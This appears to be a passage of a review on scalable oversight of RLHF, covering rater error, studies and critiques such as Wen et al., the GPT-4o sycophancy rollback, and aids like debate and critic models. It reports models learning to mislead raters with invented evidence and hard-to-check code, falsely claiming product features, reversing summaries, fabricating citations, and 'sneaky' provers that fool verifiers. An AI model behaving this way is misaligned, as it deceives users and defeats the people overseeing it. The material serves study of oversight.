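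Non-experts often see the whole answer but can't judge it. For example, someone can read every line of a proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct. Lang and Forré (2025) extend the theory to this case in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They suggest that developers could learn more from such ratings by working out what the rater believed. In a 2017 experiment, raters approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be holding a ball but was only in front of it. A developer who knew about the illusion could count their approval as a vote for grasping the ball. Similarly, the historian's approval of 2-bromopropane could count as a vote for applying the relevant rule correctly.

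The difficulty is finding out what each rater believed. Lang and Forré propose using AI models for this, but they haven't tested the idea. Even perfect knowledge of raters' beliefs may not be enough. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so no number of votes can show how much raters would mind the messages being switched off.

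### Random and systematic errors

Random mistakes do less damage than systematic ones. If 20% of votes flip at random, a 90% preference for the better answer appears as 74%, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 1. But the better answer still has the higher reward, and collecting more votes makes the estimate more precise. When raters share a gap in their knowledge, such as historians who have never heard of the peroxide exception, they mostly make the same mistake, so collecting more votes only gives a more precise estimate of their mistaken preference.

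Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how a small shared bias affects the reward. They focus on rater stress, whose effect on votes nobody has yet measured, but the arithmetic applies to any shared bias. If 20% of votes come from raters whose preferences have shifted by 15 points, an evenly matched pair of answers becomes 53–47, which gives one answer a reward advantage of 0.12. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, training at β = 10 would change the split to about 77–23.

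Such a bias is also hard to notice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The margin of error would be about 14 points, too wide to reveal a shift of 3 points.

Raters can agree with each other and still share an error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse groups of AI judges and reward models, but the same mathematics applies to people. They split each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part specific to that judge. Averaging over more judges shrinks the individual part but not the shared part. Judges disagree only because of their individual errors, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that the size of the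 shared error can't be estimated from the judges' scores alone without further assumptions. Measuring it requires an outside standard, such as known answers.

Non-experts' mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across questions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises the common assumption that a single number can describe how far raters depart from their true preferences, since biases depend on context.

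Wu tested how much it matters which votes are wrong by training reward models on votes after deliberately reversing some of them. When Wu reversed a random 30% of the votes, the smaller of two reward models still predicted more than 61% of votes correctly. Reversing the 30% with the clearest preferences left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing the 30% that were the closest calls nearly destroyed it. Non-experts probably make many of their mistakes on close calls, where both answers look plausible to them.

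Random mistakes also strengthened the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher. When Wu reversed half of the votes at random, which left no information about which answers were better, the correlation between length and reward was 0.39, compared with 0.16 when Wu left the votes unchanged.

### How large the bias is

Raters' accuracy doesn't directly determine the trained model's accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors in the reward are harmless or even help training, and that the share of pairs a reward model ranks correctly is often a poor predictor of the trained model's quality. Ranking two answers in the wrong order probably has little effect if the model will hardly ever give either of them.

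The formulas also assume unlimited votes and perfect training, which no developer has. The biggest unknown is how often raters choose a convincing wrong answer over a right one. Suppose again that 30% of a model's answers are convincing but wrong and the rest are right. Training at β = 2 lowers the share of wrong answers to 22% if raters choose the wrong answer in 45% of such pairs, but raises it to 39% if they choose it in 55%. A few hundred independent votes on pairs with known answers would be enough to tell these two cases apart, provided that the wrong answers were as convincing as those the model gives.

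## Evidence from trained and deployed models

In theory, training a model on human ratings can make its mistakes harder to catch without making it more accurate. Testing this requires people to judge a model's answers from before and after training, on questions whose correct answers are known. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

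### Raters' verdicts before and after training

Wen and colleagues used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 answered two-option questions about the long stories in QuALITY, the reading test Bowman and colleagues had used, and had to argue for the option it picked. DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with its problem, 34 on average.

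The researchers first trained both models on example solutions, then used reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- The task-specific reward model for the reading questions had learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments.
- The general reward model had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. Wen and colleagues used it on the same reading questions.
- A program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, and in a pilot study raters had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward agreed with raters' verdicts almost as well as raters agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

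Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could refer to the story and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a trial round, so the remaining raters were probably better than average. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

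These raters lacked time more than expertise, since most of them could presumably have answered the reading questions with enough time to read the story. But more time with the answer to her chemistry question wouldn't give the historian the knowledge she needs to judge it.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
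| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved in any of the three setups. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

With the task-specific reward, raters who had the story in front of them misjudged more than 50% of the reading model's answers. Because the model was right about half the time, this means they accepted a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones (a likelihood ratio below 1).

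Raters might simply have become more lenient towards all answers, but the figures suggest otherwise. Approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a right answer raises approval and lowers errors. If the share of right answers stays at c, then

change in approval − change in error rate = 2c × change in true positive rate

With c at about one half, raters' acceptance of correct answers fell by about 10 points with the task-specific reward and rose by about 2 points with the Arena reward. Their acceptance of correct programs hardly changed. Raters gave nearly all of their extra approval to wrong answers.

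Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors either. The reading raters used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, but nine of the ten made more mistakes.

### How the wrong answers misled people

Before training, many of the reading model's wrong answers were easy to spot. The model might defend one option at first and the other by the end, or support its choice with an irrelevant quotation. After training, it argued for one option throughout, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

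Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. It supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics on the benefits for national economies, and a rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." It also quoted real passages from the story that seemed to support a wrong answer, so a rater who checked the quotations would have found them in the text.

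Wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, only the trained model's program passed the rater's tests, even though it passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on running tests, which these programs often passed. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

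Wen and colleagues then trained the models for correctness, using the answer key and the full set of tests as the reward. Correctness improved this time, and the false positive rate rose much less. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

They also tried to detect the wrong programs without raters, by training a small classifier on the model's internal activations. This method had scored 99.3%, where guessing gets 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on the models trained with these rewards.

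### What the models could see during training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran this experiment's code as a first step toward building on it, and found problems that change how to read the results. They describe these problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), published in ICLR's blog track.

The most serious problem is that neither reward model for the reading questions was given the story. Each scored an argument from only the question and the two options, with no way to check whether the answer was right or whether a quotation was real. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the trained model's inputs, so a reader could easily assume that both kinds of model were given it.

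The code cut the story text given to the trained model to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the stories average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check each question, and it judged that the shortened text had too little information to settle 86 to 88% of them. When they reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

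A model in this position can't learn to be right more often, and it can increase its reward only by arguing better. A reward model without access to the story can't penalise invented quotations.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena reward. They gave the full story to both models and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also changed the reward model's instructions and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

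This is good evidence that the missing text kept the original model from becoming more accurate. It is weaker evidence about misleading answers, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. A model with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers are. In theory, accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together.

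Another of their runs suggests that the older model or its instructions contributed to the original reward hacking, which they attribute entirely to the missing text. In this run, they kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as one would expect, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell, which is how they define reward hacking.

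Their definition of reward hacking also excludes cases where the reward rises and accuracy stays flat. These cases matter for raters, because Wen's raters made many more mistakes when judging answers from models whose accuracy had barely changed.

The rerun covered one of the three setups, partly because each run took about three days on eight expensive processors. The task-specific reward model was also missing the story, so there is little reason to trust that setup more. The programming experiment had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. In a forum version of their post, the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on programming.

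### The reply and what remains

The forum version also includes a reply from Wen's team, who say the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They wanted to see how a model trained under poor supervision affects human raters, and they never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They argue that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long text. They add that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

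The reply is only partly convincing. Raters with three minutes and the story can at least search it for a quotation, while the reward model had no story to search. The verdicts used to train the task-specific reward model came from an earlier study whose judges also lacked the full story, but those judges had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The paper calls its method a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasts it with studies that induce misleading behaviour on purpose, so readers had no reason to think it included deliberate handicaps.

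On the other hand, lacking the story is somewhat like lacking expertise. The historian reading an answer about propene, like the reward model reading an argument about a story it had never seen, can tell whether the answer is consistent and confident but not whether it is true. The experiment is therefore evidence about training in which neither the model nor its grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. Some hard questions in real training data must be like this, but surely fewer than 86% of them.

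The raters' error rates are valid even if the training code had a bug, because people judged real outputs and their judgments were scored against known answers. The raters accepted 65% to 70% of the trained reading model's wrong answers with the story at hand, so training can clearly produce a model whose mistakes careful people miss when they are short of time. The experiment doesn't securely establish that ordinary RLHF produces such a model, or how large the effect would be.

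### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Evidence from a deployed product is less controlled, but it comes from realistic training. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous." In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

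OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, but none measured flattery. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, and a comparison of their clicks, choices and usage with those of other users suggested that they liked it. Some of its expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

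Users' approval had helped both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked. If users favour agreeable answers, a more agreeable model does well in both training and the user trial, so the trial was unlikely to expose the problem. The expert testers noticed something because they considered more than clicks.

The episode fits the covariance result in RLHF theory that a trait spreads if it tends to come with a higher reward. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data, and OpenAI didn't publish a test with only the thumbs reward removed. It also reported no figures on correctness, so the case shows that a model became too agreeable when OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, but not how many more wrong answers those users accepted.

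### Ratings from users and from paid annotators

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on feedback has led deployed models to mislead people, but they point out that the feedback came from users. Developers also pay annotators to rate answers, and for several reasons those ratings might have different effects.

Users mostly judge answers to their own questions, so they have more reason than annotators to favour the answer they hoped for. Annotators work from written instructions, and a developer can include questions with known answers to check how careful they are. Users can stop rating whenever they like, and those who do rate answers may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

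The form of the rating differs too. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) notes that the only free ratings companies generally get from users are a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while standard RLHF needs a choice between two answers. The second answer can help a rater who lacks expertise. If one answer names 2-bromopropane and the other 1-bromopropane, even the historian knows that there is something to look up. She would not see that disagreement if she were rating a single answer.

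A model also talks to the users who will rate it, so it can influence their ratings. The same paper describes manipulative behaviour in Llama 3 8B after repeated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It attributes this behaviour to flaws in the feedback rather than to the particular training method. If that is right, annotators' ratings protect against manipulation only to the extent that they have fewer of the same flaws.

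Users have one clear advantage over annotators because they sometimes find out whether an answer worked. A programmer who runs the suggested code knows within seconds whether it works, while an annotator may never run it. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User ratings are probably most informative when users see results quickly, and least informative when a wrong answer sounds pleasant and takes months to fail.

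The two groups also overlap. Voters on Chatbot Arena are users, but they compare two answers, so the ratings used to train the general reward model in Wen's experiment had features of both kinds. None of these studies ran a clean test, which would train the same model separately on each kind of rating and then measure its accuracy and raters' false positive rate.

### Satisfaction before the truth comes out

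Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined models trained to satisfy users immediately. In their main experiment, set in a simulated shop, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G support, but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of product features. For the cheapest product, the researchers set the entry for the requested feature to yes, no or unknown, and recorded how often the assistant told the customer that the product had the feature.

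These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Entry in the assistant's table | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| No | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The likelihood ratio applies to the assistant's claims as well as to a rater's verdicts. Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when it didn't. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so a customer learned very little from the claim. Evaluators were still more satisfied with the trained assistant, and more than 80% of its answers got the highest rating.

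After training, the model still seemed able to identify the facts. Liang and colleagues used the probabilities it assigned to the options of a multiple-choice question to estimate what it treated as true. They conclude that training weakened the link between these estimates and what the model told the customer more than it made the estimates less accurate. The training presumably rewarded good news whether or not it was true.

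In this setting, honesty was unusually likely to lower a model's rating. The researchers always asked about the cheapest product, where a missing feature disappoints the customer most, and the customer couldn't check the answer before rating it. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with AI assistants in various roles, four kinds of misleading language, including unsupported claims and statements that are true but misleading, increased by only 8 to 10 points. The smaller effects are uncertain because a language model did the labelling, and people who labelled such language often disagreed with each other.

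The shop is still a fair model of one situation non-experts face. A patient may rate a reassuring explanation of a symptom immediately, long before anyone knows whether it was correct.

### Changes at each stage of training

Developers of some open models publish versions from several stages of training, so researchers can see when a behaviour appears. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise short documents that presented a claim as the finding of a large study. Each document had two versions, one making a claim the model would agree with and the other a claim it would reject. A faithful summary reports the claim as written, with any disclaimer clearly separate. The researchers measured how much less often a model's summaries were faithful when it disagreed with the claim.

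The gap grew most during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

| Model | Gap after training on example answers | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

The summaries also became more misleading. On health, science and social topics where the larger Tulu model disagreed with the document, the share of summaries that stated the opposite of the document's claim without telling the reader rose from 6% to 47%. Someone who read only the summary could not tell that the claim had been reversed. Later training on checkable answers undid only part of this increase.

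This is a failure to report a source accurately, not a factual error. For example, if a document claims that a vaccine causes some disease and the summary states that it doesn't, the summary is correct about the vaccine but misrepresents the document. Zahraei and colleagues suspect, but haven't shown, that the preference pairs had marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answer. When they ran the training themselves without safety data, DPO still added 11.5 points to a gap of 8.7. The study also doesn't show that human raters' mistakes were responsible.

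Invented citations more closely match the problem of raters who can't check answers. Voters on one public site favoured answers with more citations, even when the citations didn't support the claims, so training on such votes could reward models for inventing them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 56.7% in models with further training.

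The most informative comparison changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models but not in the original three base models, a difference of 47.8 points between the two groups. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations.

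These results don't prove that raters' preferences caused the fabrication. Models with further training are better at following instructions, and a model that always supplies what it is asked for will supply citations even when it has no real ones to give. Before collecting data, Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would increase most in the cases that most encouraged it, but this didn't happen. The answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven," because settling it would require changing the reward during training.

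### Training for persuasion and training for correctness

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, changed the reward, using one that measured persuasion rather than approval. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models that tried to change their minds. The researchers used more than 56,000 of these conversations to train a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. They then had Llama models write at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the highest-scoring one.

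This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale of agreement and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy is small, but choosing the best of a dozen replies is only a mild form of optimisation. Accuracy differed much more between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's later stages of training. The details of that training aren't public, so the difference can't be traced to user ratings in particular. The update that OpenAI withdrew came about a month after the March version.

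The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more. The reward model scored replies with more factual claims higher, and the conversations with the most such claims tended to be less accurate. Rewarding these replies, like preferring thorough answers, can therefore make errors more common even if nobody finds the errors themselves convincing.

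Training models on persuasive conversations doesn't always make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and the models' persuasiveness hardly changed.

Rewarding correctness directly has the opposite effect to that seen in the shop experiment. *TruthRL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a truthfulness reward that also accounts for whether the model declines to answer. Models trained this way gave more correct answers and fewer confident false ones, with the best balance when "I don't know" was neither rewarded nor penalised. They also improved on mathematics problems outside the training material. These results agree with what Wen and colleagues found when they used the answer key as the reward, but both methods need known answers for the training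 questions.

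## Experiments that give raters help

Most questions that raters can't judge have no answer key to train on, so researchers have also tried to help people while they judge. The best-studied method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than either picks the winner. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If one debater makes a false claim, the other can point out the flaw, so the person only has to follow the objection instead of finding it.

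### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters to stand in for future models. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The two-option questions came from the QuALITY reading test. Debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either ended the debate or gave up a few points for another round.

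The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

The two methods also led to different mistakes. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the expert had obscured the evidence. Michael and colleagues expect debate's advantage to grow as models get better at arguing, because greater skill should make the first kind of mistake rarer and the second more common. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, they found no difference between the two methods.

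Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported stronger results with models as debaters. Human judges answered 88% of similar story questions correctly, compared with 60% without debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) then used models as judges and added tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters could. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

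Much of the gain in the story experiments therefore probably came from the quotations. A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand a genuine passage from it, and two opposing debaters will tend to find the passages that matter. By contrast, the historian judging the propene question could read the entire chemistry textbook, but she doesn't know which parts of it apply.

### The lone adviser as a comparison

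Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the adviser is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since a real model may be right much more often.

Suppose the judges were right 90% of the time with an honest adviser and 58% of the time with a dishonest one, which averages to the observed 74%. If the adviser were honest nine times out of ten, they would be right 87% of the time, better than the 84% they reached after debates. A judge who always copied this adviser would be right 90% of the time.

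Debate could still be useful for finding such a model's mistakes, but not for replacing its answers. Suppose the model has answered 1,000 questions, 900 of them correctly. In each debate, one side defends the model's answer and the other attacks it, and judges pick the correct side 84% of the time.

| Judge's verdict | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the model's answer | 756 | 16 |
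| Sides against it | 144 | 84 |

A developer who followed every verdict would lower accuracy from 90% to 84%. But 98% of the answers judges upheld are right, and an expert who rechecked only the 228 rejected answers would find 84 of the 100 mistakes. These figures are optimistic, because judges would probably do worse on the questions the model gets wrong.

Recchia and colleagues tested a one-round version of debate, in which participants read two written arguments. Participants were only as accurate as a model that was right 75% of the time.

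### Debates between recent models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The topics included supersonic airliners and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules. About half of the 507 participants started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

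Participants picked the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single adviser, which had to defend the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

| Kind of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
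| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One debate each, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows are statistically significant. But the 16-point gain from a single debate probably overstates its effect, because the debate group happened to start about ten points below the adviser group and would have risen to about 50% just by guessing again. Its final score of 58% isn't clearly better than guessing in a group of this size (about 90 people, judging by the percentages). The other groups that read debates scored between 54% and 63% afterwards, so reading debates does seem to have a real but modest effect.

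Asking a model would have worked much better. Carro and colleagues also showed the pairs to five commercial models they considered less capable than the debaters. These models saw no debate and weren't told to hold a particular belief, and they picked the true statement 85% to 93% of the time. A participant who copied the worst of them would have scored at least 20 points higher than the best group of people did after debates. For questions like these, debate doesn't yet give people a reason to trust their own verdict over a model's.

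Confident verdicts were more often correct. Among participants who read a debate on the statements they judged, either alone or before a group discussion, accuracy was 61%. It was 75% for the 28% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Group discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63% to 62%. The weighted vote worked better, perhaps because people who vote separately don't adopt each other's mistakes.

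*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, used claims about COVID-19 and recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate again beat a single adviser. People's final judgments correlated with the truth at 0.41 after debates and 0.20 after sessions with a single adviser. When the adviser agreed with someone's initial belief, the belief often grew stronger whether or not it was correct. Debate helped people with mainstream views most, while for the sceptics it mainly reduced overconfidence, so it may be least helpful to the people who most need correcting.

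All of these experiments test whether debate helps a person judge the answer to a single question. Debate was originally meant for training models, which would learn to argue honestly because dishonest arguments lose. That requires honest arguments to win reliably, and the evidence on this is mixed. Carro and colleagues review a 2026 study that found debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Another study they review, which used weak models as judges, found that debaters became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Human judges may not share those weaknesses.

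### Written critiques

A critic model looks for faults in an answer and describes them, without defending an alternative. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe one that OpenAI built for computer code in 2024. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded what each bug was. The researchers used these records to train the critic and to test whether its critiques mentioned the inserted bug.

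The critic caught more of the inserted bugs than people paid to review code, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People who wrote reviews with the critic's help caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They contributed mostly by discarding false alarms.

False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and the model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions. The critic then flags 80 wrong answers and 180 right ones. A rater who believes every critique ends up with 80% accuracy, below the 90% she would get by accepting every answer. If she dismisses three-quarters of the false alarms and upholds three-quarters of the valid objections, she catches 60 mistakes, rejects 45 right answers, and reaches 91.5%.

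A rater who is given a critique no longer has to find the mistake, but she still has to judge whether the alleged mistake is real. The specialists who audited research reports for Huang and colleagues did this well, although they were working in their own fields. A non-expert can do it when the critique points to something she can check. For example, the historian could take a few minutes to look up whether peroxides change where the bromine attaches, but she would have to take a critic's word that the answer ignored the relative stability of two radical intermediates.

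*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a comparison closer to real training than consultancy in which a coin flip decides which side the adviser argues. A weak judge sees a problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, either alone or with a critic's argument about it. The judge's verdict becomes the training reward. As the title indicates, the argument helped, but the judges were models, so the result is weak evidence about human raters. The paper also cites research on four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised model grew stronger.

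### Training models to write answers people can check

Developers can also try to make the answers easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school-level mathematics problems. They first trained a model with a reward only for correct final answers, not for showing its work clearly. The model got better at the problems, but people with limited time made more mistakes when checking its solutions.

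The researchers then trained two kinds of model in repeated rounds:

- A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
- A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

The verifier then trained on the new sneaky solutions, so it became harder to fool. Over the rounds, people also became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, although this part of the training used no human ratings. Solutions that a small model could follow were apparently easier for people to follow too. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone.

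People became less accurate at checking the sneaky solutions. The method produces a clear, helpful model and a second model that is better at misleading people. A developer would release only the helpful one. When Wen and colleagues used the answer key as the reward, they saw a milder form of the problem with training for correctness alone.

This training also needs known answers, so it can help with questions beyond raters' expertise only if a clear style learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones. School mathematics suits it unusually well because a clear solution shows every step. A clear explanation of why propene gives 2-bromopropane would have misled the historian as much as a muddled one.

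### Specialists who can only rule out their own field

Some questions span several fields, so no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only about her own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often tell that it isn't heart disease.

For a question with K options, each belonging to a different field, the researchers pick one option at random and ask the specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, they have the answer. Otherwise they have ruled out only that option, so a model that chose it is wrong, but a model that chose another may be right or wrong.

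This is enough to estimate how accurate a model is. A wrong answer has one chance in K − 1 of being the option that the specialist ruled out. So, among the questions where she said no,

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of the model's answers that specialists ruled out

If each question has four options and specialists rule out 10% of a model's answers, the model's estimated accuracy is 70%, even if nobody knows the right answer to any of the questions.

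Ruling out one option provides less information than giving the answer, so the method needs more labels. Yin and colleagues show that it needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many for the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy.

| Options | Model's accuracy | Labels needed per ordinary label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 50% | 5 |
| 16 | 90% | 17 |
| 16 | 20% | 71 |

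On abstracts of medical papers, the accuracy estimated from ruled-out options was 69%, close to the 70% from ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the method was nearly useless because its estimate of 11% had a typical error of about 16 points. The researchers also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for ways of combining models. The combinations it found outperformed standard hand-designed ones.

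No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the "no" answers from existing answer keys, so every one was correct. Real specialists would make mistakes, and even a low error rate can distort a model's measured accuracy. If specialists wrongly rejected the correct option 10% of the time when it lay in their field, and made no other errors, a model that is right 90% of the time on four-option questions would appear to be right about 82% of the time. The unaided specialists in Huang and colleagues' study made far more mistakes than that, although they were judging whole claims and not just whether a case belonged to their field.

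The method also measures a model across many questions, so it can't show that a particular answer is right unless the researchers happen to ask the right specialist. And it needs answer options that belong to clearly different fields. The two products in the propene question both belong to organic chemistry, so the historian couldn't rule out either.

Splitting a task into smaller parts is a more general version of the same idea and has a similar limit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some parts will still require judgment, such as deciding how relevant an experiment is to a conclusion, and experts may disagree about them. Splitting helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but one bad judgment about an important experiment can invalidate the conclusion even if people judge every other part correctly.

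### Answers that no critic can refute

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes having people check specific claimed errors instead of judging whole answers. An answer counts as correct if no critic can point out a specific error in it that a person confirms. Someone who can't check a 50-page proof may still be able to check whether one step follows from the one before it.

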